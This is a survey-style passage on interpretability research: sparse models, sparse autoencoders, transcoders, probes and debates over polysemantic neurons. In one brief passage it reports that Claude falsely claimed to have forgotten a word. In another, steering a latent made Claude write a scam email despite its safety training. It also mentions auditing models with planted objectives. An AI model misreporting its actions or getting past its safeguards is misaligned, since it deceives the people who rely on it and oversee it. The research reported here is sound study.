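For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. Rudin's position gives reason to hope for this kind of improvement, but sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, in both training and use.

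Much of this is due to hardware. Modern chips multiply large, regular blocks of numbers very quickly, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, whose specialised units perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, while its other units perform about 60 trillion. They think the software could be improved but believe that this kind of sparsity can never be as efficient as dense computation. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

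By comparison, SoLU added almost no overhead, and the limit on active neurons in *Sparse Transformer* required layers about 2.3 times as wide. Those designs leave almost all connections in place, so even clean neurons may have thousands of links for an analyst to follow. Weight sparsity adds far more overhead because it is meant to make the connections readable too.

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to get some of the benefit of sparse models without all of their drawbacks. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for recurring circuits that might also exist in larger models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other before every attention module and MLP. Researchers could then study a concept in the sparse model and change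 it in the ordinary one.

The researchers tried this with the quotation marks. They changed the sparse model's signal from "double" to "single", translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a pair only on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception or refusals. The sparse model would then describe the ordinary one, and the description's accuracy would depend on the bridges, so this version loses part of what made a readable model attractive to Rudin.

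Other designs constrain different parts of the model. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model so that each attention component attends to only a few earlier tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, and attribution graphs became simpler. The method simplifies the attention patterns that Anthropic holds fixed in its graphs, and it is much less demanding than making the weights sparse, but it doesn't change the MLP neurons. A more radical design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, replaces each weight with a learned curve that a person can plot. It takes more computation to train than a standard MLP, and nobody has convincingly shown that it works at the scale of a large language model.

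### Do the sparse circuits describe the model?

A small circuit is easy to read, but the full model may do the task another way. The search for a circuit accepts any set of nodes that performs well when all the others are frozen at their average, so it might assemble a circuit that the model does not rely on in that form. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other inputs, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass.

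Jacob Drori examined this problem in a 2026 post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. He reproduced the main results and presented four lines of evidence that the extracted circuits are unfaithful. The 16-fold difference in circuit size may therefore overstate how much of the real computation someone can read. But his criticism is of the extraction method, so it doesn't show that sparse models are as hard to understand as ordinary ones.

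Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid circuits and tasks altogether. They take a single nonzero weight in an MLP, set it to zero, and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then reads those passages and writes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The researchers test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not:

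recovery = share of the damage repaired by restoring the weight where the rule applies

inverse = share repaired by restoring it everywhere else

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else only cuts the increase to 0.009, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would undo the whole increase without explaining what the weight does.

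| Model | Passes on one new sample of text | Passes reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the share of reliably interpretable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that matter most to the loss were reliably interpretable. These results don't depend on the extraction method that Drori criticised, and they support the claim that sparse training makes a model more readable.

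About 85% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model have no reliable short description of when they matter. Some of these weights have effects too small to measure well, and others may have descriptions that the language model failed to find. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases, and a full explanation would have to include both.

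### Does monosemanticity help or harm performance?

If clean neurons made models perform better, nobody would have to weigh safety against performance. Two groups using different measures of monosemanticity have reached opposite conclusions about whether they do.

Wang, Di and colleagues, in *Learning from Emergence* (2024), suggest that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. To detect such neurons quickly during training, they measure how unusual a neuron's activation is:

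score = (activation − average activation)² / variance

A high score means that the neuron has moved far from its usual level, as you would expect from one that responds to a single specific thing. The researchers then discouraged high-scoring neurons during training and reported better results on language, image and physics simulation tasks.

Yan and colleagues argue for encouraging monosemanticity in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity* (2024). They found no clear relation between a model's size and its degree of monosemanticity, which undermines the suggestion that large models do well because they have less of it. They used the correlation between features as a proxy for monosemanticity, on the theory that units with separate meanings should not rise and fall together. They added a penalty for correlated features to preference training, in which a language model learns to favour answers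 that people prefer over those they reject. With the penalty, activations became more diverse, the model separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin, and performance improved on three datasets.

Neither measure counts how many meanings a neuron has. If a neuron's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and it fires on a fraction q of inputs, its average activation is q and the variance is q(1 − q), so its score when it fires is (1 − q)/q. A neuron for one feature that occurs once in 1,000 inputs scores 999. A neuron for five unrelated features, each just as rare and never present together, fires five times as often and still scores 199. But a clean neuron for a feature present half the time scores only 1. The measure mostly detects rarity, so Wang and colleagues may have shown that discouraging neurons that seldom fire helps.

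Conversely, uncorrelated neurons can each respond to more than one feature. Suppose two independent features, a and b, have the same variance, and one neuron's activation is a + b while the other's is a − b. The covariance of the two neurons is the variance of a minus the variance of b, which is zero, so they are uncorrelated even though each responds to both features. A penalty on correlation would not affect this pair. The benefits that Yan and colleagues report could therefore come from more varied representations, whether or not any neuron acquired a single meaning.

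The two groups also changed different kinds of training, so their results can both be correct. Jermyn and colleagues could measure the effect more directly because they had made the features themselves. In their main task, clean neurons made no detectable difference in models with the narrowest layers, did slight harm as the number of neurons approached the number of features, and helped once there were more neurons than features. To repeat that comparison in a language model, researchers would first need a reliable list of its features.

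## The case for separating features after training

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list a model's features without redesigning the model. Developers train the model in the ordinary way, and researchers then train a second network, the SAE, to separate the model's activations into features. The model itself doesn't change, so it loses no performance, and no new constraint makes its features harder to find. The extra work falls to the researchers, who have to train the SAE and decide how far to trust its results.

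### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point, such as an MLP or the residual stream. Each recorded list of numbers, x, is a training example for the SAE, which has two layers. The encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

W and b are the encoder's weights and biases, and c is a constant list. Each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ is how strongly the SAE uses that direction for this input. The directions form the SAE's dictionary. Many researchers call each entry a latent, which leaves open whether it matches a feature the model uses.

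Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce this loss, averaged over all examples:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

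The earlier layer with two dimensions and three features shows why the penalty is necessary. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0). Latent activations of (2, 0, 0) reproduce this exactly, but so do (3, 1, 1), because the three directions sum to zero. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.4 for (2, 0, 0) and 1.0 for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the description with one active latent.

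An encoder can find this description by using the three directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.1 for each latent. The totals are then 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, and ReLU leaves (1.9, 0, 0). The reconstruction, (1.9, 0), is slightly too short, but its loss is 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39, lower than the 0.40 for an exact reconstruction. The penalty therefore makes the SAE underestimate the strength of the features it finds, a problem known as shrinkage.

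Now suppose that the first two features are both present with strength 1, so x = (0.5, 0.87). The same encoder gives (0.4, 0.4, 0). The right features are active, but the SAE's reconstruction is (0.2, 0.35), which is only 40% of the correct length.

In general, you can't recover three feature strengths from two numbers. It is possible here only because few features are present at once, and even then, finding the best sparse description becomes computationally hard as the dictionary grows. More powerful algorithms than SAEs exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features the model itself could not access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. They also argued that the SAE's squared-error loss avoids the problem in their one-neuron example, where training favoured a mixed neuron.

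### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 the main question was whether latents were easier to understand than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples from their one-layer model, which had 512 neurons. They studied one SAE with 4,096 latents most closely.

One author rated a mixture of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Unlike in the SoLU test, the examples came from the whole range of activations. A score above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant he could not even form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The sample was small, with 162 latents and neurons in total.

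The researchers also had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each unit, then use the explanation to judge which tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% of the time for neurons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A search through individual neurons would miss the latent for Arabic script, whose effects the researchers tested by intervention. Its direction has a coefficient of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights. An SAE on that model also had a latent for Arabic script, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

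A one-layer model is very weak, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024, describes three SAEs for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Many latents represented abstract concepts. One was active on several kinds of programming error but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Another was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

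Nobody could rate millions of latents by hand, so the team relied more on language models. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text. It did significantly better on the latents.

The team then steered the model by holding a latent at a chosen value while the model ran. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they raised the programming-error latent on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they pushed that latent far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Raising a latent for scam emails could make the model write a scam email, which its safety training normally prevented.

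One experiment examined a simple form of dishonesty. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. Raising the activation of a latent for inner conflict, or of another for openness and honesty, made the model reveal the word instead.

Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the model does on its own, because the team often set activations far higher than any that occur naturally. The team also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of latents for deception or power-seeking, since a model trained on many stories about betrayal would be expected to represent it.

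### What the dictionary leaves out

One way to measure how much an SAE misses is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. If the SAE has left out something that matters, the loss rises. Bricken and colleagues compared this increase with the increase from setting the MLP's activations to zero:

share recovered = 1 − (increase with reconstruction) / (increase with zeros)

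The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, so running the model on reconstructed activations did 21% as much damage as removing the MLP. The largest dictionary, with 256 latents for every neuron, recovered 94.5%. "Towards Monosemanticity" advises considerable caution about these figures, because each further gain may require many more latents and some of the latents that contribute to the score are not interpretable. It also suggests that some polysemanticity might be hidden in the latents' low activations, where researchers had suspected it in SoLU models.

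For Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary's reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Concepts that are rare in the training data are the most likely to lack a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. They estimated that finding a dedicated latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion working latents. About 65% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. An SAE that lacks a latent for a concept can still represent it through a combination of broader latents. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

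The team thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. With existing methods, extracting every feature from every layer would take much more computation than training the model did. But only the analysis needs this extra computation, whereas OpenAI's sparse models need extra computation whenever anyone uses them.

### Latents that split and latents with gaps

A larger dictionary also splits some of the latents found by smaller ones into several, which is called feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, the text encoding that had its own neuron in a SoLU model. With 4,096 latents, they found three. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded its examples and found that they contained ordinary text. In the smallest dictionary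 for Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco corresponded to two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

The new distinctions can be real. For example, the latent for digits made another digit less likely to come next, because the tokenizer would have combined two adjacent digits into one token. But if the number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary, it is hard to say when a list is complete. Bricken and colleagues thought this mattered less than it seemed, since a small dictionary could summarize a larger one. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were unsure whether a single true set of concepts exists.

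In feature absorption, a specific latent also encodes a more general feature, so the general feature's own latent stays inactive on some inputs where the feature is present. Suppose a model represents "place in California" and "San Francisco" by perpendicular unit directions p and q. A text about San Francisco has both features, so its activation is p + q. If the SAE has a latent for each direction, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the San Francisco latent instead has the direction p + q, it can reproduce the activation alone, for a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ.

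Training therefore favours a California latent that does not activate on text about San Francisco. The reconstruction is just as good, and every text that does activate the latent is about California, so the usual check of inspecting those texts would not reveal the gap. Someone who relied on the latent to find all texts about California would miss those about San Francisco. A latent for dishonest statements could likewise miss a particular kind of dishonest statement.

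### The same tradeoff, or a flaw of the tool?

As in the earlier tradeoff, an SAE gives clean units for some features and leaves others in a remainder that nobody can read, but it doesn't displace anything inside the model. Researchers can compute the remainder exactly for any input by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation, whereas in SoLU models they could only suspect that hidden features existed. They can also try a larger dictionary or a different design without retraining the model.

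To find out how much of the problem comes from the SAE itself, researchers need activations whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such activations by combining 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. They then gave four modern SAE designs 3,200 latents each, enough to have one for each feature.

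When all the features were equally common, three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One closely matched only three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. It found 99.9% of the features. Since one SAE could solve the problem, the others failed because of their design.

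The results were different when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A rare feature contributes so little to the total error that learning it hardly reduces the SAE's loss. Similarly, in the toy models, a feature's importance to the loss determined whether it got its own neuron.

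Shrinkage and absorption result from the sparsity penalty, so better designs may fix them. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a hierarchy of latents and seemed to reduce absorption substantially, though they were among the designs that did badly on Korznikov's artificial data. The neglect of rare features looks more like the old tradeoff reappearing in the SAE. A larger dictionary helps, but the researchers would also need a way to make the SAE learn features that rarely affect its loss.

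### High scores from random networks

Nobody knows the true features of ordinary language models, so researchers have judged SAEs largely by how well people or programs can explain the latents. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested this measure on a model that had learned nothing, which they made by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the latents from the shuffled model were active on a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the original model's activations had a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

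Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on larger models. They compared trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each SAE, they had a language model explain 100 latents, then use each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text activated the latent.

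The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the model could not recognise repeated tokens. The scores fell to about chance.

A random network can score well because it still passes on information about its input. If a latent is active only on the word "file", its explanation will be simple and accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about files. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The trained models probably had more abstract latents, but the score did not measure abstractness. The researchers claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs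 have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with public weights. In some, the latent directions had to stay near their random starting values. In others, either the directions or the encoder's weights were fixed at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On predicting a concept, such as a text's language, from one latent, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A third test checked whether researchers could change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained ones 0.72.

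The baselines that did best were partly learned. Their directions could move until they had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. SAEs with completely fixed directions did worse on some measures, explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85% and scoring about 0.6 on the test of changing facts. Still, they did well enough to show that a dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions will contain some useful ones by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general.

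### Simpler methods on practical tasks

Another way to judge an SAE is by whether it helps with a task that people care about for other reasons. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark that includes steering a model so that its answers to ordinary instructions involve a chosen concept. SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment had shown that latents could change a model's behaviour, but not that they were a better way to do so than alternatives such as asking the model to talk about the bridge.

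Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes on a task closer to safety monitoring, detecting when a user has harmful intentions. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds the results to get a score. They fit the weights to requests to Gemma 2 9B that were labelled harmful or harmless. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones quoted dangerous text but only asked the model to count the words in it. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

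The linear probe beat the SAEs on this final test. The team had expected the reverse, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than a probe that uses every number. The probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. No single latent could separate even the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

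The team also fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of requests, but 0.048 lower for new kinds. The SAE had therefore discarded information relevant to harmful intent, and the loss was much easier to see on the new kinds of requests.

It is less clear what the result implies about the model's concepts. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture that even a perfect SAE should not be expected to capture in a small set of latents. Smith and colleagues came to doubt their prediction that a good SAE should win this comparison. But they noted that other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. In March 2025 they announced that they would make basic SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably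 invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a wider study of probes. SAEs often showed a promising advantage that disappeared when the researchers tried harder to find a good alternative. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted SAEs to outperform the alternatives, but there was not yet much evidence that SAEs were useful in their current form.

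### The defence of SAEs

All of these tasks start with a concept someone has already chosen. A linear probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples of them, so it can't reveal a problem nobody has thought of. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, accepts that they may be worse at acting on known concepts but argues that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. For example, SAEs might reveal an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions or a new predictor of illness in medical data.

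When Smith and colleagues looked for SAE latents that separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the best seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

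This makes discovery a more promising use for SAEs than steering or classification, but also a harder one to test. Researchers can score a classifier against labels, but an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether there was anything to find. One solution is to test auditing on models with planted objectives, because whoever planted them knows what the auditor should find. Smith and colleagues count auditing among the few uses of SAEs that still looked promising.

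Later steering results are also more favourable to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to AxBench with better ways to select and label latents. SAEs then performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small set of additional weights. This suggests that the earlier failure came partly from choosing the wrong latents or mislabelling them, rather than from a lack of useful latents. But the best results relied on supervision, so they don't support the idea that the right latents can be identified without labelled examples.

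### Transcoders

An ordinary SAE describes the activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same encoder, dictionary and sparsity penalty, but it takes the input to an MLP and tries to reproduce the output:

MLP(h) ≈ c + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Each latent's encoder weights determine when it activates, and its direction dᵢ determines its effect. Researchers can estimate how strongly one latent drives another in a later layer by taking the dot product of the first latent's direction and the second's encoder weights. In an ordinary model, they would have to trace the same influence through thousands of mixed neurons.

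*Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the problem that training may spread a feature over several layers, because it makes little difference which layer computes it. An SAE on one of those layers would capture only part of the feature. Anthropic's attribution graphs address this by using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs.

Transcoders reproduce an MLP's output with some error, and they can do so by steps that the MLP does not take. Smith and colleagues expected that neither transcoders nor SAEs would transform the field any time soon. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders against random versions. The same procedure would work on transcoders, but they do not assume that it would show the same gaps. As of 2026, transcoders remain a source of hypotheses about circuits, and SAEs are one tool among several. Some newer methods, including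 the Jacobian lens, don't need a learned dictionary.

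## The case that most neurons were interpretable all along

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they believe that models with too few neurons pack unrelated features into the same neurons. That belief now faces two challenges. Neurons can become mixed by accident even when a layer has enough of them for every feature, and many of the neurons researchers called mixed may have had a single meaning that nobody recognised.

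### Mixing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes how a neuron can come to represent unrelated features by chance, which it calls incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, so one neuron happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do, and training strengthens that response. If something also pushes the layer to use few neurons at a time, that neuron ends up as the only one representing the feature. But the same neuron may start with the strongest response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and it may then keep both.

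The group's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works this out for a network much like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It has at least as many neurons as features, each input contains exactly one feature, and a penalty λ discourages activation in the hidden layer. Let w be a feature's weight on one neuron and |W|² the sum of the squares of all that feature's weights. If we leave out a constant and ignore the other features, training changes a positive weight at the rate

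rate = (1 − |W|²)w − λ

The first term raises large weights faster than small ones, while the penalty lowers all of them equally. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 on three neurons, and λ is 0.12. The squares add up to 0.78, so the weights change at rates of 0.034, −0.01 and −0.076. The largest weight grows, while the other two eventually shrink to zero.

If two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with the same sign, each distorts the reconstruction of the other when present, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, training doesn't separate them. When a dog sets the neuron to 1 and an aeroplane sets it to −1, the ReLU at the output removes the error, as in the example with two features and one hidden unit. Sharing a neuron saved space in that example, but here the neuron stays mixed even if the neuron next to it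 represents nothing.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1 in m chance of starting on the same neuron, and half of those pairs have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up mixed. The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons roughly matched the formula, which predicts 64 for the narrowest network and four for the widest. By the same formula, getting the expected number down to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

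The capacity argument still holds, since a layer with more features than dimensions has to make some of them share. But researchers can't infer from mixed neurons that a layer has more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues similarly write that a collection of neuron labels doesn't establish how many features a layer holds or the angles between them. If much of the mixing in real models is accidental, better training might remove it without hurting performance, as Jermyn and colleagues did in a toy network by changing the starting biases. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes another method: duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

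It is still unclear how much of the mixing in real models is accidental. In this network, features never occur together, so sharing a neuron does no harm. A commenter on the report predicted that the mixing would mostly disappear if features sometimes coincided. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. Language models also don't usually have this penalty on activations, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

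### The cat-and-car neuron

Lecomte and colleagues accept that their neurons are mixed, but Nick Cammarata disputes that most neurons are. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which did much to popularise the idea of superposition, and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the standard examples. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

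The best-known example is the neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The pairing was familiar before *Zoom In*, and Black and colleagues trace it to a 2017 article that describes a neuron responding to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Cammarata had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, and his answer was a V shape.

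Almost any two things have something in common, so a label invented after seeing the images is weak evidence until it predicts new cases. The V-shape label does this fairly well. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push it the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The label "cats or cars" would have predicted none of these results. The V shape also has to account for the cat legs in the original description.

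Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. He also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and he and Olah thought this stored the car in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same shape.

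Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition could explain why mixing increased with depth, but Cammarata blames an architecture in which deep layers learned badly. He added later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

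He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions cover broader concepts. A small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons caused arbitrary mixing, the smallest versions should have had the most of it. The experiment bears directly on the capacity argument because it varies the number of neurons. It's less clear that the result carries over to language models. An image classifier has to recognise a limited set of objects, whereas a language model gains from knowing millions of rare facts, and in the toy models rarity makes it useful for features to share neurons.

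*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) finds that sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic neurons in the network's early layers into cleaner features. This seems to be evidence against the view that most neurons were interpretable all along, but a successful split doesn't show whether the network had combined the parts arbitrarily. An autoencoder might also split a V-shape detector into cat and car features, just as larger dictionaries split "San Francisco" into eleven latents.

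### Recursive generalization

Cammarata has a rival explanation for the neurons that still look mixed, which he calls recursive generalization. He compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the combination was random.

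A harder case for Cammarata was a neuron in a frontier language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some web addresses encoded in base64 and on some Bengali text. *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the essay, quotes Cammarata as thinking that he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata then decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" in both. Bricken and colleagues had a similar experience with their third latent for base64.

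*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives some independent support. A neuron that responds to both financial banks and river banks would usually count as polysemantic, but it may be responding to the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings. Based on its tests, the paper concludes that most of the overlap in standard measurements comes from shared word forms and only a small remainder is superposition.

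Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. In the toy models, features share a neuron if they are rare and seldom occur together, whatever they mean. If Cammarata is right, features share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so an auditor who has found one meaning knows roughly where to look for the others. Some known neurons fit both accounts. For example, the neuron for a mixture of non-English languages combines features that are obviously related but rarely occur together.

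### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata also audited neurons in language models. His largest figure is for Qwen3-32B, an open model. An MLP neuron's activation in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each side, or pole, separately. In preliminary work, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. He says larger models, including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

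For comparison, he cites a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, interpretable by its loosest measure. Hindustan Times reports that he has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

| Model | Units | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
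| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A language model can predict the activations from a written explanation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | about 90% |

Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. GPT-2 XL's weights have not changed since OpenAI released the model in 2019, so the rise in its figure from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, an easier standard or both. The rise is too large to be chance, since a sample of 500 neurons gives a standard error of only about two percentage points. Researchers could separate the effects of the tools and the standard by writing new explanations for the same 500 neurons and scoring them with the 2023 test.

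The higher figure of 90% comes from a different model and counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. Counting poles is reasonable, because later layers can distinguish positive activations from negative ones. But a neuron that responds to unrelated things on each side then counts as two clean poles. The dog-and-aeroplane neuron, which Lecomte and colleagues use as an example of a mixed neuron, would count as clean on both sides.

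### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but, IBTimes UK reports, didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. He objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

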